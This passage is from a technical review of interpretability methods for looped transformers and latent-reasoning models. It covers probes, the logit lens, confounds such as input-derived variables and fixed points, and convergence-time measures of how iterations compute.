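An untied network can also form a staircase. At the higher learning rate, where the untied network failed, the probes found at most the first node, at layer 27 or later. Sesodia and colleagues then added a loss that rewarded correct predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24, and two of five seeds solved the task. In one of them, the nodes appeared at layers 10, 17, 22 and 24, a staircase with uneven steps. The looped network formed its staircase without this added loss.

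The number of iterations affects the pace. Sesodia and colleagues compared three looped networks on eight-hop queries and plotted the seeds that answered at least 95% correctly.

| Block | Iterations | Seeds plotted | Onsets of the eight hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 16 | 3 | about one hop per iteration in two seeds, complete by iteration 12; the third seed skips most nodes |
| 4 layers | 8 | 3 | roughly one hop per iteration |
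| 8 layers | 4 | 2 | several hops within single iterations; answer during iteration 4 |

They conclude that a looped network makes about one hop per iteration when it has enough iterations and several when it doesn't. But the networks with fewer iterations have deeper blocks, so each network evaluates 32 layers in total. The results also fit a roughly constant number of layers per hop, regardless of where each iteration begins and ends. Training a block of fixed depth with different numbers of iterations would distinguish the two explanations. The four-layer block with four iterations solved the task in two of five seeds, but they did not probe it.

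The twelve-hop test, which ruled out a backward walk in one seed of the two-layer block, gives some further evidence about timing. In probes on the random split, the second node was most readable after iteration 4 and the twelfth after iteration 16. The first node was an exception, peaking at iteration 7, so a node can be most readable well after the network first computes it.

The threshold also obscures partial readability. The seed that skips most nodes on eight-hop queries got 96% of four-hop queries right, although selectivity peaked at 0.33 for its second node and 0.30 for its third. Both nodes count as never readable, but a selectivity of 0.33 corresponds to a probe accuracy of about 39%, six times chance. The network may encode these nodes weakly, or in a form that a linear probe only partly detects.

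### Probe or logit lens

Another method, the logit lens, stops the loop early and applies the network's own output layer to the hidden state, which shows what the network would have answered at that point. The lens has no weights of its own to train, so it can't learn the task by itself. Nodes 10 to 15 take two tokens each, so Sesodia and colleagues scored a node by the probability of all its digits and the mark that ends the answer.

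In one seed of the four-layer block, the lens gave the node of hop t when the loop was stopped after iteration t, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. Nodes that the walk had already passed never got a probability above 0.10. But the trained probes still detected each passed node with at least half its peak selectivity for about two more iterations. The hidden state apparently keeps old nodes for a while in a form that the output layer does not use.

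The lens tracked the walk in only one seed for each of the three iteration counts. In the other seeds it showed only the answer, and in the networks with eight or four iterations the answer was reliable only after the last iteration. The trained probes had found a staircase in all three plotted seeds of the four-layer block, so Sesodia and colleagues would have missed the intermediate nodes in two of them if they had used only the lens.

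A probe finds a variable wherever a linear rule can extract it, including in directions that the network's output never uses. The lens detects only what the output layer would turn into an answer at that moment. Because the output layer receives only the last state, training doesn't force the network to store intermediate nodes in the format of a final answer. Failing to find the nodes with the lens is therefore weak evidence that they are missing.

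### Distances and sorted lists

A classifier can read out a node because it is one of 16 labels, but Bellman-Ford's distance estimates are numbers, so the probe for them is a regression. The regression targets form a table with one row for each step and one column for each node. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) describes the same layout for the intermediate distances that the CLRS benchmark supplies for Dijkstra's algorithm, another shortest-path method. In a graph network, the natural place to look for a node's estimate is that node's vector, but in a transformer that receives a list of edges, the experimenter may have to search for the position that holds it.

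A regression cannot have infinity as a target, so the experimenter can train a classifier to tell finite estimates from infinite ones and fit the regression only to the finite ones. If all lengths are small whole numbers, a single classifier can instead treat each distance, including infinity, as a class.

A control works for regression as well. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, permutes the targets at random, refits the probe ten times and reports

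error reduction = 1 − (probe error / control error).

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than the control scores 0.

A probe can easily score high on distances, because many estimates reach their final value early. In the example with nodes A to D, nine of the twelve entries in the table for steps 1 to 3 already equal the final distance, so a probe that could read only the final distances would get 75% of the table right. The informative entries are the other three: B's 4 at step 1, D's infinity at step 1 and D's 5 at step 2. The score on such temporary values should be reported separately.

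For insertion sort, each element's label is its place in the current list. With the input 3, 1, 4, 2, the element 3 is in places 1, 2, 2 and 3 after the four insertions, and the element 2 is in places 4, 4, 4 and 2. A separate probe for each element and depth predicts this place. The experimenter can then count the correctly placed elements or use a stricter test that requires the whole prefix to be right.

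No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to fit such probes to distance estimates or sorted prefixes in a recurrent or graph network. The closest work uses other methods. *MINAR* (2026) examines a two-layer graph network, trained on shortest paths so that its layers correspond to two steps of Bellman-Ford, and searches for the smallest set of connections that performs the computation. *Mind The Gap* (2025) sets a graph network's weights by hand so that it runs Bellman-Ford, with the cumulative distance in the first component of each hidden vector. Such a network would be a useful test for a distance probe, because the experimenter knows in advance what the probe should find.

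In sorting, most researchers train the network on the intermediate values, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos did. The decoder for these values is trained along with the network, so its success is little evidence of what a network develops without such training. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) compares graph networks trained on insertion sort with and without these targets. The network trained with them retained some of the algorithm's sequential order. The network trained without them settled almost all its outputs in the first few iterations, which suggests parallel processing and is a reason to doubt that a later probe study would find growing sorted prefixes.

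### Looped transformers and least squares

The closest existing study of continuous variables in a looped transformer concerns regression. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, gave networks up to 40 examples of an unknown linear function of 20 numbers and asked for its value at a new point. If X holds the example inputs and y their outputs, the least-squares estimate of the function's weights is

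w_ols = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Gradient descent reaches the same estimate by repeating the update

w(t) = w(t−1) − η Xᵀ(X w(t−1) − y),

where η sets the size of the change. If it starts from zero, its first step gives ηXᵀy. Yang and colleagues probed for Xᵀy and w_ols, which are therefore the direction of the first step and the destination of the whole trace.

Their probe was more flexible than a linear one. It took a learned weighted average over the positions and passed the result through a small neural network with 64 hidden units. They trained a separate probe for each depth and each number of examples. For the control, they trained the probe on problems in which every weight of the unknown function was 1, so it could learn only about the inputs, and then tested it on random functions. The real probes did better than this control.

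In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the probes recovered the two quantities best around layer 10 and less well after that. In the looped transformer, which repeated a single layer, the probes' error kept falling with each iteration.

Gradient descent would produce this steady refinement, but so would any other method that approaches the least-squares answer gradually. The training also encouraged it, since the loss scored the outputs of iterations 15 to 30 and not just the last. Testing for gradient descent itself would require a probe whose label at iteration t is w(t) for a particular η, and Yang and colleagues did not fit one.

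## Why can a readable variable mislead?

A probe can recover an algorithm's variables from a network that does not run the algorithm. The regression study by Yang and colleagues did not rule this out. The cause may be the probe, the test problems or the algorithm's trace, and each needs its own control. A probe can also fail to recover the variables from a network that does run the algorithm.

### Variables that follow directly from the input

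After t insertions, insertion sort holds a sorted copy of the first t items. That copy depends only on those items, which the hidden state usually still contains, so a probe can do part of the sorting itself.

Even a linear probe can get a long way. Suppose the items are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the probe predicts an element's place in the sorted prefix. An element of value v is larger than each of the other t − 1 elements with probability v, so its expected place is 1 + (t − 1)v, which is a linear function of its own value. The usual score for such a prediction is

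R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the target),

where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The places have variance (t² − 1)/12 and the prediction's mean squared error is (t − 1)/6, which gives R² = (t − 1)/(t + 1). For 16 items that is 0.88. A score of 0.88 would look like good evidence of sorting, yet the probe needs nothing except the embedding of one number.

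Dai and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they probed the language model Qwen3-1.7B on sequences from hidden random processes. Their target was the belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Like the sorted prefix, the belief is a function of the input. A probe limited to the nine directions of greatest variation scored well in the earliest layers and again in layers 20 to 26. With 243 directions, it recovered the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. Each probe was also trained and tested on sequences from only one process, so the probe itself could learn that process's probabilities.

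The belief that probes read in the early layers apparently had little effect on the model's predictions. For a process that changes state slowly and emits noisy symbols, probes already scored well in layers 0 to 2. But when Dai and colleagues replaced the entire vector in those layers with one from another sequence, the prediction did not move toward the other sequence's belief. Later layers may have rebuilt the belief from earlier positions, which the experiment left unchanged. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but the replacement failed altogether.

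Shuffled labels don't expose this confound, because selectivity stays high even when the probe computes the real variable from the input. A better control is to fit the same probe to the embeddings x(0), before the first iteration, and count only the improvement over that score. For sorting, the experimenter can also fit a probe to each element's value alone.

### Steps that already contain the answer

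A network that holds only the final distances matches most of the Bellman-Ford trace in the example with nodes A to D. Even in steps 1 and 2 alone, it matches five of the eight estimates, missing only B's 4, D's ∞ and D's 5.

A regression score makes the problem even harder to see. Without the infinite estimate, the other seven have a mean of 2 and a total squared deviation of 24. The final distances differ from two of these estimates by 1 each and match the rest, so the total squared error is 2 and R² = 1 − 2/24 ≈ 0.92.

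Scoring the three temporary values separately exposes such a network, but the values are not equally informative. B's 4 is the length of the edge A→B, which the prompt states, and D's ∞ only reflects that A has no edge to D. D's 5 is the only estimate that is absent from both the final distances and the prompt's information about D. A small graph has few such estimates, so an experimenter should generate graphs in which many estimates change more than once, for instance by making the direct routes long.

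Sorting has the same weakness. The list 3, 1, 4, 2 has 16 labels, which give the place of each element after each insertion. Eight of them equal the element's place in the input, and six equal its place in the sorted list. The other two, both for the element 3 while it is in second place, equal neither. The permutation walk largely avoids this overlap, because a walk of up to 15 hops on a 16-node cycle never visits the same node twice, so no intermediate node can equal the answer.

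### Two processes that both converge

Suppose one method halves its error at every step and another cuts its error by a fifth. After eight steps, the first has 0.4% of its initial error left and the second has 17%, but their errors over the eight steps correlate at 0.94. A high correlation between a network's intermediate outputs and an algorithm's estimates may therefore mean only that both improve quickly at first and slowly later.

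Fitting a new probe at every iteration makes matters worse. Take gradient descent for least squares, starting from zero, and suppose that the inputs vary equally in all directions, so that XᵀX is a constant c times the identity matrix. The update then simplifies to

w(t) = (1 − (1 − ηc)^t) w_ols.

Every estimate w(t) is a multiple of the final answer, w_ols. If a network's hidden state held w_ols from the first iteration on, a linear probe trained separately for each iteration t could learn the multiplier and recover w(t) exactly, for any η. The probes' outputs would then match the algorithm step by step even though the hidden state never changed.

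A single probe used for all iterations can't be fitted to each iteration separately. Another control is to choose inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ, gradient descent with step size η covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t of the distance to the least-squares solution in t steps. If η is small enough, it therefore learns the directions of large variation first. A network that solves for all directions at once would not show this order.

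R² can also be low for an accurate probe. Dai and colleagues point out that it becomes unreliable when the target hardly varies at a given step, because the variance in the denominator approaches zero. The source node's estimate in Bellman-Ford is always 0, so its R² is undefined even for a perfect probe. If some node's estimate is 5 in 99% of the test graphs and 6 in the rest, the variance is about 0.01, and a probe that is typically off by 0.1 has an R² of roughly zero. The same error on a target with a variance of 4 would give an R² of 0.9975. Dai and colleagues therefore report the mean squared error beside R².

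### Leaks between training and test problems

A probe can succeed by memorizing if the same problem, or part of it, appears in both its training and test data, which is why Sesodia and colleagues split the data by whole prompts.

Testing the probe on new inputs isn't enough for every task. When a network sorts lists of random digits, the sorted prefix after three insertions depends on only three digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. If the probe trains on 4,000 lists, about 98% of new lists begin with a combination that appeared in training, even though the full lists are all different. The experimenter has to reserve some combinations for the test set or draw the numbers from a much wider range. Sequences need similar care because the belief at one position is often close to the belief at the next. Dai and colleagues therefore kept all positions of a sequence together in either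 the training set or the test set.

Information can also leak between queries in a single prompt. Each prompt in Sesodia and colleagues' experiments contains five queries that ask for the same number of hops and sometimes start from the same node. During training, they scored the last query, on which a network that only copied earlier answers would have scored about 0.36. For the trained networks, they scored only the first query.

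But their probes used all five. By simple counting, about 12% of the queries repeat the start node of an earlier query in the prompt, so the network can look up the answer there. That might make the answer slightly more readable in early layers, but far too little to push a probe over the 0.5 threshold, and it doesn't affect the intermediate nodes.

### Values left over from earlier iterations

Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so an old value stays in the hidden state until a later layer cancels it or other additions obscure it. Training on the final answer alone does little to make the network remove old values.

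In the four-layer block of Sesodia and colleagues, nodes stayed readable for about two iterations after the walk had passed them. At one hop per iteration, a probe would find about three nodes at once, the current one and its two predecessors. An experimenter who examined only one iteration might wrongly conclude that the network handles three hops in parallel or weighs several candidate nodes.

Comparing successive iterations shows which node is new, so the timing claim should rest on when each node first becomes readable, not on how long it stays readable. The logit lens offers a second check, since it gave almost no probability to nodes already passed in the seed where it followed the walk. Later iterations might still use the old nodes, and ruling that out would require an intervention that alters only an old node.

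### The same pattern without recurrence

These controls all concern the probe or its targets. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) instead retested two published claims about hidden reasoning, using networks that lack the supposed mechanism.

The claims concern language models that reason without writing text. Between the question and the answer, such a model computes a series of vectors called latent thoughts, each of which becomes the input at the next position. The recurrence runs along the sequence rather than through a looped block, but the interpretation problem is the same. Two training methods for these models are Coconut, which replaces written reasoning with latent thoughts in stages, and CODI, which trains the model to compress a written explanation into latent thoughts.

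Aswal and colleagues trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 small, with six recurrent thoughts. Their main control kept Coconut's staged training and extra positions but filled the positions with learned vectors, called pause tokens, so no thought became the input to the next. Another control kept the recurrence but disrupted the training order by drawing examples from a different stage 30% of the time. For the readings, they also used plain GPT-2 and a version trained to write out its reasoning.

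The first claim came from a graph task, in which a model has to follow chains of logical statements to a target. Coconut's developers had observed that the model first spreads its probability over several nodes and then concentrates it on those that lead to the target. They interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all nodes one hop away, then all nodes two hops away, and so on. To measure the pattern, Aswal and colleagues stopped the model after k thoughts, appended the word "Every", and compared the probabilities it gave to the nodes at depth k (depth 1 when k = 0). The table gives the percentage of problems in which the most probable of these nodes led to the target.

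| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 63.8 | 65.1 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| Pause tokens, no recurrence | 65.1 | 64.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Coconut, disturbed training order | 90.7 | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 70.9 |
| CODI | 64.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Plain GPT-2 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 57.7 |

The model with pause tokens reproduced Coconut's rise, and its probabilities became concentrated in the same way. On a scale from 0 (a single candidate) to 1 (an even spread over the candidates), the pause-token model fell from 0.51 to 0.13 and Coconut fell from 0.43 to 0.14. The model with recurrence and a disturbed training order showed the reverse trend, which suggests that training order matters more for this pattern than recurrence does. The last column covers only 182 problems because few of the graphs are that deep.

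A ranking of candidates can also mislead when all of them have low probabilities. Plain GPT-2 ranked a correct candidate first in 81.3% of the problems before any thought, but it solved 2.4% of them. The candidates together had a probability of only 0.07, so the ranking compared numbers close to zero.

The result means that recurrence can't be inferred from the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that Coconut performs search. Even a model with pause tokens can pass information between positions through attention, and it might search within its layers. The pause-token model also reproduced the pattern when Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, although in that experiment the disturbed training order no longer reversed it.

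The second claim was that CODI uses its thoughts as a scratchpad for arithmetic. A logit lens shows intermediate results of word problems at every other thought position. In the new experiment, CODI's thoughts contained such a result in 75.1% of problems at the first position, 0.5% at the second and 73.0% at the third, and the alternation continued. But the model trained on written reasoning, which had never had latent thoughts, also alternated, with 51.6%, 7.1% and 40.6% at the same positions. Averaged over all positions, intermediate results appeared more often in the pause-token model than in CODI (62.1% against 41.5%), even though it solved far fewer problems.

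The order of the results did not support a scratchpad either. CODI's thought at the first position matched the first written step in 63.9% of problems, but its thought at the fifth position matched the corresponding step in 3.2%. Part of that drop may reflect problems with fewer than five steps. CODI's strict alternation disappeared in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time and measured accuracy again.

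| Model | Graph task, with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Pause tokens, no recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, disturbed training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | about 80% | about 80% | 41.8% | about 25% |

Coconut's breadth-first pattern comes from the graph task, where the model does practically as well without any thoughts. The thoughts matter a great deal on arithmetic, but the pattern did not appear there. In this model, then, finding a readable pattern in the states did not indicate that the states were important to performance.

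A model that succeeds without its thoughts may still use them when they are present, because another part of the network could take over once they are removed. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on one problem, replaced selected vectors with those from its run on another problem, and measured how far the output moved toward its output on that other problem. On the graph task, replacing the thoughts had no effect, but replacing the question's vectors had a large one. On arithmetic, replacing all the thoughts together had the strongest effect in both Coconut models and in CODI.

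They also looked for the few directions in each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and found about 12 in Coconut for the graph task and 127 for arithmetic. Deleting these directions on the graph task did not reduce accuracy, but multiplying them by large factors changed the answers of Coconut and the pause-token model more often than multiplying random directions did. They conclude that the use of thoughts is a matter of degree. The amplification is weak evidence about normal operation because factors as high as 100 may create states that the model never produces itself. Aswal and colleagues raise this concern about one sudden jump in their Llama results.

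Another of their baselines is useful for anyone fitting an update rule to successive hidden states. They predicted each thought from the earlier ones, using linear and nonlinear models, and compared the R² with that of copying the previous thought. On the graph task, no fitted rule meaningfully beat copying for Coconut, CODI or the pause-token model, so a high R² there would reflect thoughts that barely change. On arithmetic, copying predicted the thoughts of both Coconut models and CODI poorly, and the fitted rules did better.

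The models were small, and each learned only one task. Still, the same design applies to looped transformers, where the natural control is an untied network that solves the same task. The untied network of Sesodia and colleagues also formed a staircase once they supervised its intermediate layers, so a staircase alone does not prove that sharing weights across iterations produced it.

### When the variable seems to be missing

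The opposite error is to conclude that the network skips a step when probes fail to find it. The clearest case is seed 44 of Sesodia and colleagues' two-layer block, which answered 99% of eight-hop queries although the probes never found hops 2 to 7.

On four-hop queries, the logit lens after iteration 13 in seed 44 gave the second node, the third node and the answer a probability of about 0.28 each, averaged over 5,000 prompts. In a normal seed, the lens showed these nodes one after another, with peaks of 0.53, 0.93 and 1.00. The information was evidently present in seed 44, since three nodes of the walk shared most of the probability.

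At least two explanations fit. The state may contain the nodes without a clear record of their order, so a probe for one particular hop could do no better than chance among them. With three nodes, chance is 33%, close to the 36% to 39% that the probes for hops 2 and 3 reached at best. Or the network may advance at different speeds on different prompts, as one of the models in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* did, and averaging over prompts would then blend several clean walks. Inspecting individual prompts would help distinguish the two. If speeds differ, the lens should concentrate its probability on one node on each prompt. If the order is missing, the lens should divide its probability among nodes on each prompt, and a probe trained only to detect whether a node lies on the walk should succeed.

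Neither explanation has a direct test yet, and the nodes could also sit at another position or in a nonlinear code.

The logit lens can also miss information that the network uses. In the networks of Sesodia and colleagues, the hidden state has 256 numbers per position, but the vocabulary has only 18 tokens. The output layer computes one weighted sum per token, so it responds to at most 18 directions of the hidden state. The other 238 can affect the output only through the normalisation before the sums, which scales all 18 scores together. If a node were stored entirely in those 238 directions, later iterations could use it, but the lens would not show it.

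Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, studied another such gap, which they call the readout blind spot. Many models normalise each vector just before the output layer, dividing it by its root-mean-square size. Write the vector as H = s·u, where s is its size and u its direction. The output is then the same for every s, and so is the loss L. Since L(e^τ H) does not change with τ, its derivative at τ = 0 vanishes:

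⟨∇L(H), H⟩ = 0.

Training on the outputs therefore puts no direct pressure on the size, even if it scores every iteration. The loop, however, carries the size along. If each layer normalises its input and adds its result to the original vector, one iteration gives roughly

F(su) = su + b(u),

where b(u) depends only on the direction. The part of b(u) that points along u changes the size, and the rest turns the vector by an amount proportional to 1/s. A large vector therefore turns slowly.

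Sharma and Vu trained language models with 44 and 129 million parameters that loop a block four times, with a loss after every iteration. With a normalised output layer, the average vector size reached 39,207 and 56,051 by the last iteration and varied widely between seeds. Without the normalisation, the average sizes were 44 and 77. Sharma and Vu also multiplied the final vectors of Ouro, a published looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the loss hardly changed.

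For the logit lens, this means that the hidden state can change greatly and systematically while every reading stays the same. The small normalised model had almost the same loss after one iteration as after four, so its output looked settled while the state kept growing, which is a problem for any test of convergence. However, the size of the state did not seem to hold information the model needed. When Sharma and Vu reset every vector to the size it had after the first iteration, the loss of the normalised models rose by at most 0.0005.

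The size can also mislead a probe by revealing the iteration number. In one normalised model, the root-mean-square size grew by about 258 per iteration once the early changes had died down. A probe shared across all iterations could infer the iteration number from the size, and the experimenter might mistake that for a reading of the algorithm's progress. Fitting the probe to both the raw and the normalised vectors would expose this, because dividing by the size removes the cue. The risk depends on the architecture, since Sharma and Vu deliberately removed the normalisation between iterations, while models that keep it, such as Ouro, reset the size before each new pass.

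## Is the loop still computing, or has it already settled on an answer?

Many looped networks reach their answer well before the last iteration, and the remaining iterations then reveal little about how they found it. Two common tests depend heavily on those iterations. A skip test leaves out one iteration and checks whether the network still reaches the same answer, on the assumption that an algorithm should fail if it misses a step. A similarity test compares the hidden states or attention patterns of successive iterations, on the assumption that a repeated algorithm should look alike each time. Zhang and colleagues show that each test gives the same result for every network that has settled, whatever it computed beforehand.

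### What a fixed point hides

Write G for one iteration on a particular input and h_t for the hidden state after iteration t. A fixed point is a state h\* that another iteration leaves unchanged:

G(h\*) = h\*.

If G(h\*) = h\*, where G is the update the loop applies at each iteration, then further iterations leave h\* unchanged. Suppose that a network runs for 12 iterations and reaches h\* after the fifth. The experimenter can skip up to seven iterations without changing the answer, because at least five remain and the network still reaches h\*.

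Similarity tests fail for the same reason. An attention pattern depends only on the state that enters the layer. The same is true of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the state before an iteration alters the state after it. If the state no longer changes, both are identical from one iteration to the next.

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a single number is updated by the rule x → (x + 1)/2, which approaches 1 from any starting point. Starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Another rule could jump to 1 in its first iteration and stay there. After ten iterations, the two results differ by less than 0.001, and skipping the tenth iteration hardly affects either. Only the first few iterations show that one rule approached the answer gradually and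 the other did not.

Trained networks rarely reach a fixed point exactly, but a small movement is enough to cause the problem. In a loop that treats every iteration alike, skipping k of T iterations always gives h_{T−k}, the state the network would have had if it had stopped k iterations early. If the state moves by at most ε in each of the last k iterations, then

‖h_T − h_{T−k}‖ ≤ kε.

The output therefore stays the same unless it was already close to flipping. Zhang and colleagues derive a different bound, which is small if G shrinks small differences between states. The simpler bound doesn't need this condition, which trained loops may violate. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, studied small looped networks that solve Sudoku puzzles. Even after a network had solved a puzzle and its state had nearly stopped changing, one iteration typically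 amplified a small change in the worst direction by a factor of about 27. The state stayed nearly still because the network's own movement did not closely follow that direction.

In loops with iteration markers, such as those of Sesodia and colleagues, each marker slightly changes the function the loop applies. Skipping an iteration is therefore not equivalent to stopping early, and a state that one iteration leaves unchanged may change in the next.

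Similar states do not guarantee a fixed point either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer's attention pattern can change between iterations by at most a constant times the change in its input, if the inputs stay bounded. The paper also describes a case where cosine similarity misleads because it compares only the directions of two vectors. In randomly initialised loops without input injection, the state can grow without limit. As in Sharma and Vu's networks, the direction of a large state barely changes between iterations, even though the state never settles.

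### Sixty-four networks that the tests could not rank

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers on two tasks, adding one to a binary number and running parity, which requires outputting at every position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The networks also differed in whether they had input injection, whether they received position information, how the number of iterations depended on length, and which seed they used.

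All 64 networks solved every problem at the training lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. Even among networks that differed only in their random seeds, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, so apparently only some had learned a procedure that extends to longer inputs.

The skip test did not distinguish between the 50 networks that solved enough inputs of length 24, because removing one iteration never caused a solved example to fail. Similarity scores did vary, with cosine similarity between successive states ranging from 0.59 to 0.94 and Jacobian similarity from 0.85 to 0.99, but no score had a rank correlation with generalisation stronger than 0.32 in either direction. In the last third of the iterations, the state of every network moved by less than 1% of its size per iteration, as the fixed-point explanation requires.

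### Convergence time

Zhang and colleagues therefore measure when the answer settles. Let ŷ_i(t) be the output decoded at position i after iteration t, using the network's own output layer. For an input of length n that the network solves, the convergence time is

τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that ŷ_i(t) = ŷ_i(T) for every t ≥ k.

The largest value over all positions, τ_max(n), is the iteration after which no part of the decoded answer changes.

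Take the running parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, which is 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose that a network solves one more position in each iteration and outputs 0 wherever it has not yet computed the parity. The decoded outputs are then:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After iteration 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After iteration 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After iteration 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
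| After iteration 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convergence time τ(4, i) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Here τ_max is 4, the number of iterations the network needed. Position 3 has a convergence time of 1 only because its correct output happens to equal the default 0. Zhang and colleagues describe τ as an upper limit on when the computation finished, since a result may exist in the state before the output layer can decode it. But τ can also be too small, as it is at position 3, when an early output is correct by chance. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, the same network would have a τ_max of 2. The risk of such chance matches is greatest when there are only two possible outputs.

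Measuring τ_max at a single length gives little information about the algorithm, but how τ_max grows with length distinguishes the main candidates. Some tasks have a shortcut that takes a fixed number of iterations at any length, so τ_max stays constant. For parity, for example, attention can count the 1s in the whole prefix at once. In a parallel scan, the grouping method described earlier, the stretch that each position has combined doubles at every iteration, so τ_max grows logarithmically. A serial computation extends the solved part from left to right by a constant amount per iteration, so τ_max grows linearly.

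| Input length | Shortcut taking 2 iterations | Parallel scan | Serial, 1 position per iteration | Serial, 2 positions per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 32 | 2 | 5 | 32 | 16 |

For inputs of length 4, three of the four have the same convergence time, but by length 32 the differences are obvious. Zhang and colleagues require solved inputs of at least three lengths before they assign a network to a class.

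They then checked the measure on a task that forces serial computation. The network had to compute running parity, but each token became visible only at its own iteration, so no position could be solved earlier. The slope of τ_max against length was 1.00, as expected.

The check on the flat case was less clear-cut. As a control, they used parity networks that always ran for the same number of iterations. These networks had slopes of 0.39 to 0.41 over the few lengths they solved, so τ_max was limited by the number of iterations but not constant. The calibration also did not include a network known to perform a parallel scan. It therefore shows that τ recognises serial computation, but gives less assurance that τ would recognise the alternatives.

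### The speed rule

The main experiments used the task described earlier, computing running products of rearrangements, in which loops extend the solved part of the sequence at a roughly constant rate. Training sequences had up to 32 elements. After each iteration, Zhang and colleagues measured the solved prefix, which is the number of correct outputs before the first error.

The speed v, the number of positions that each iteration adds to the prefix, depended on how many iterations the network had in training. If a network must solve n positions in T iterations, it has to cover at least n/T positions per iteration. The measured speeds were close to this minimum:

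v ≈ n_train / T_train.

| Task | Training iterations for length n | Required speed n/T | Runs | Median measured speed (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 rearrangements of four objects | 2n | 0.5 | 4 | 0.51 (0.51–0.52) |
| Same | n | 1 | 2 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) |
| Same | n/2 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 (1.93–2.13) |
| Same | n/4 | 4 | 2 | 4.00 (3.60–4.00) |
| Same | about log₂ n + 3 | varies with n | 16 | 2.00 (1.86–2.42) |
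| 60 even rearrangements of five objects | n | 1 | 16 | 0.96 (0.08–1.03) |
| 120 rearrangements of five objects, pairs first | n | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Running parity | n | 1 | 4 | about 1.5 |

The rows for four objects come from the smallest network, whose block has two layers. Across 23 models with eight different required speeds, the measured speed was proportional to the required speed raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04 (a 95% interval). An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the required speed doubles the measured speed.

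A constant number of layers per hop could have explained the permutation walk results, but the runs with four objects rule out a constant number of layers per position on this task. The block always had two layers, while the speed rose from 0.5 to 4 positions per iteration, so the network used four layers per position at the slowest speed and half a layer at the fastest.

Retraining gave further evidence that the number of iterations sets the speed. Zhang and colleagues took networks that had learned to multiply the 24 rearrangements at one position per iteration and continued training them with only about log₂ n + 3 iterations, which raised their speed to 2.4 positions per iteration. Retraining fast networks with more iterations slowed them from 2.4 to 1.2. All four seeds kept solving the task in both cases.

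The rule can fail at both high and low speeds. With the 60 even rearrangements, the speed was 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 when training required 0.5, 1 and 2, but only about 2.5 when it required 4. Parity networks never went slower than 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, however many iterations they had. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to attention, which can combine several bits as easily as two. A network with many iterations therefore finishes early and leaves the rest unused, which would explain why the skip test found nothing in the parity networks.

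The logarithmic schedule should favour a parallel scan. It allows eight iterations for 32 elements, and a scan could finish in five. Yet the networks worked serially at about two positions per iteration, so they covered only the first 16 positions in eight iterations. The same small network reached four positions per iteration when every training length required it, so it had the capacity to work faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its speed was a compromise, since the schedule requires four positions per iteration at length 32 but only 0.8 at length 4.

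They call the rule an empirical regularity. To show that training favors the slowest adequate solution, they would also have to find faster solutions that are just as easy to learn, and they did not search for any. A constant speed does not mean that the network multiplies one element at a time. A two-layer block that solves four more positions in each iteration must combine several elements within a layer or have combined some of them in earlier iterations.

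### Running the loop for longer

If a network's answer is wrong because the loop stopped too early, extra iterations should fix it, starting with the earliest unsolved positions. If the network has already settled on an answer, extra iterations should change nothing. The table shows the share of positions answered correctly after different numbers of iterations at test time.

| Network and test length | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
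|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 rearrangements, length 32 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 | – |
| 120 rearrangements, length 64 | – | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 24 rearrangements, logarithmic schedule, length 32 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
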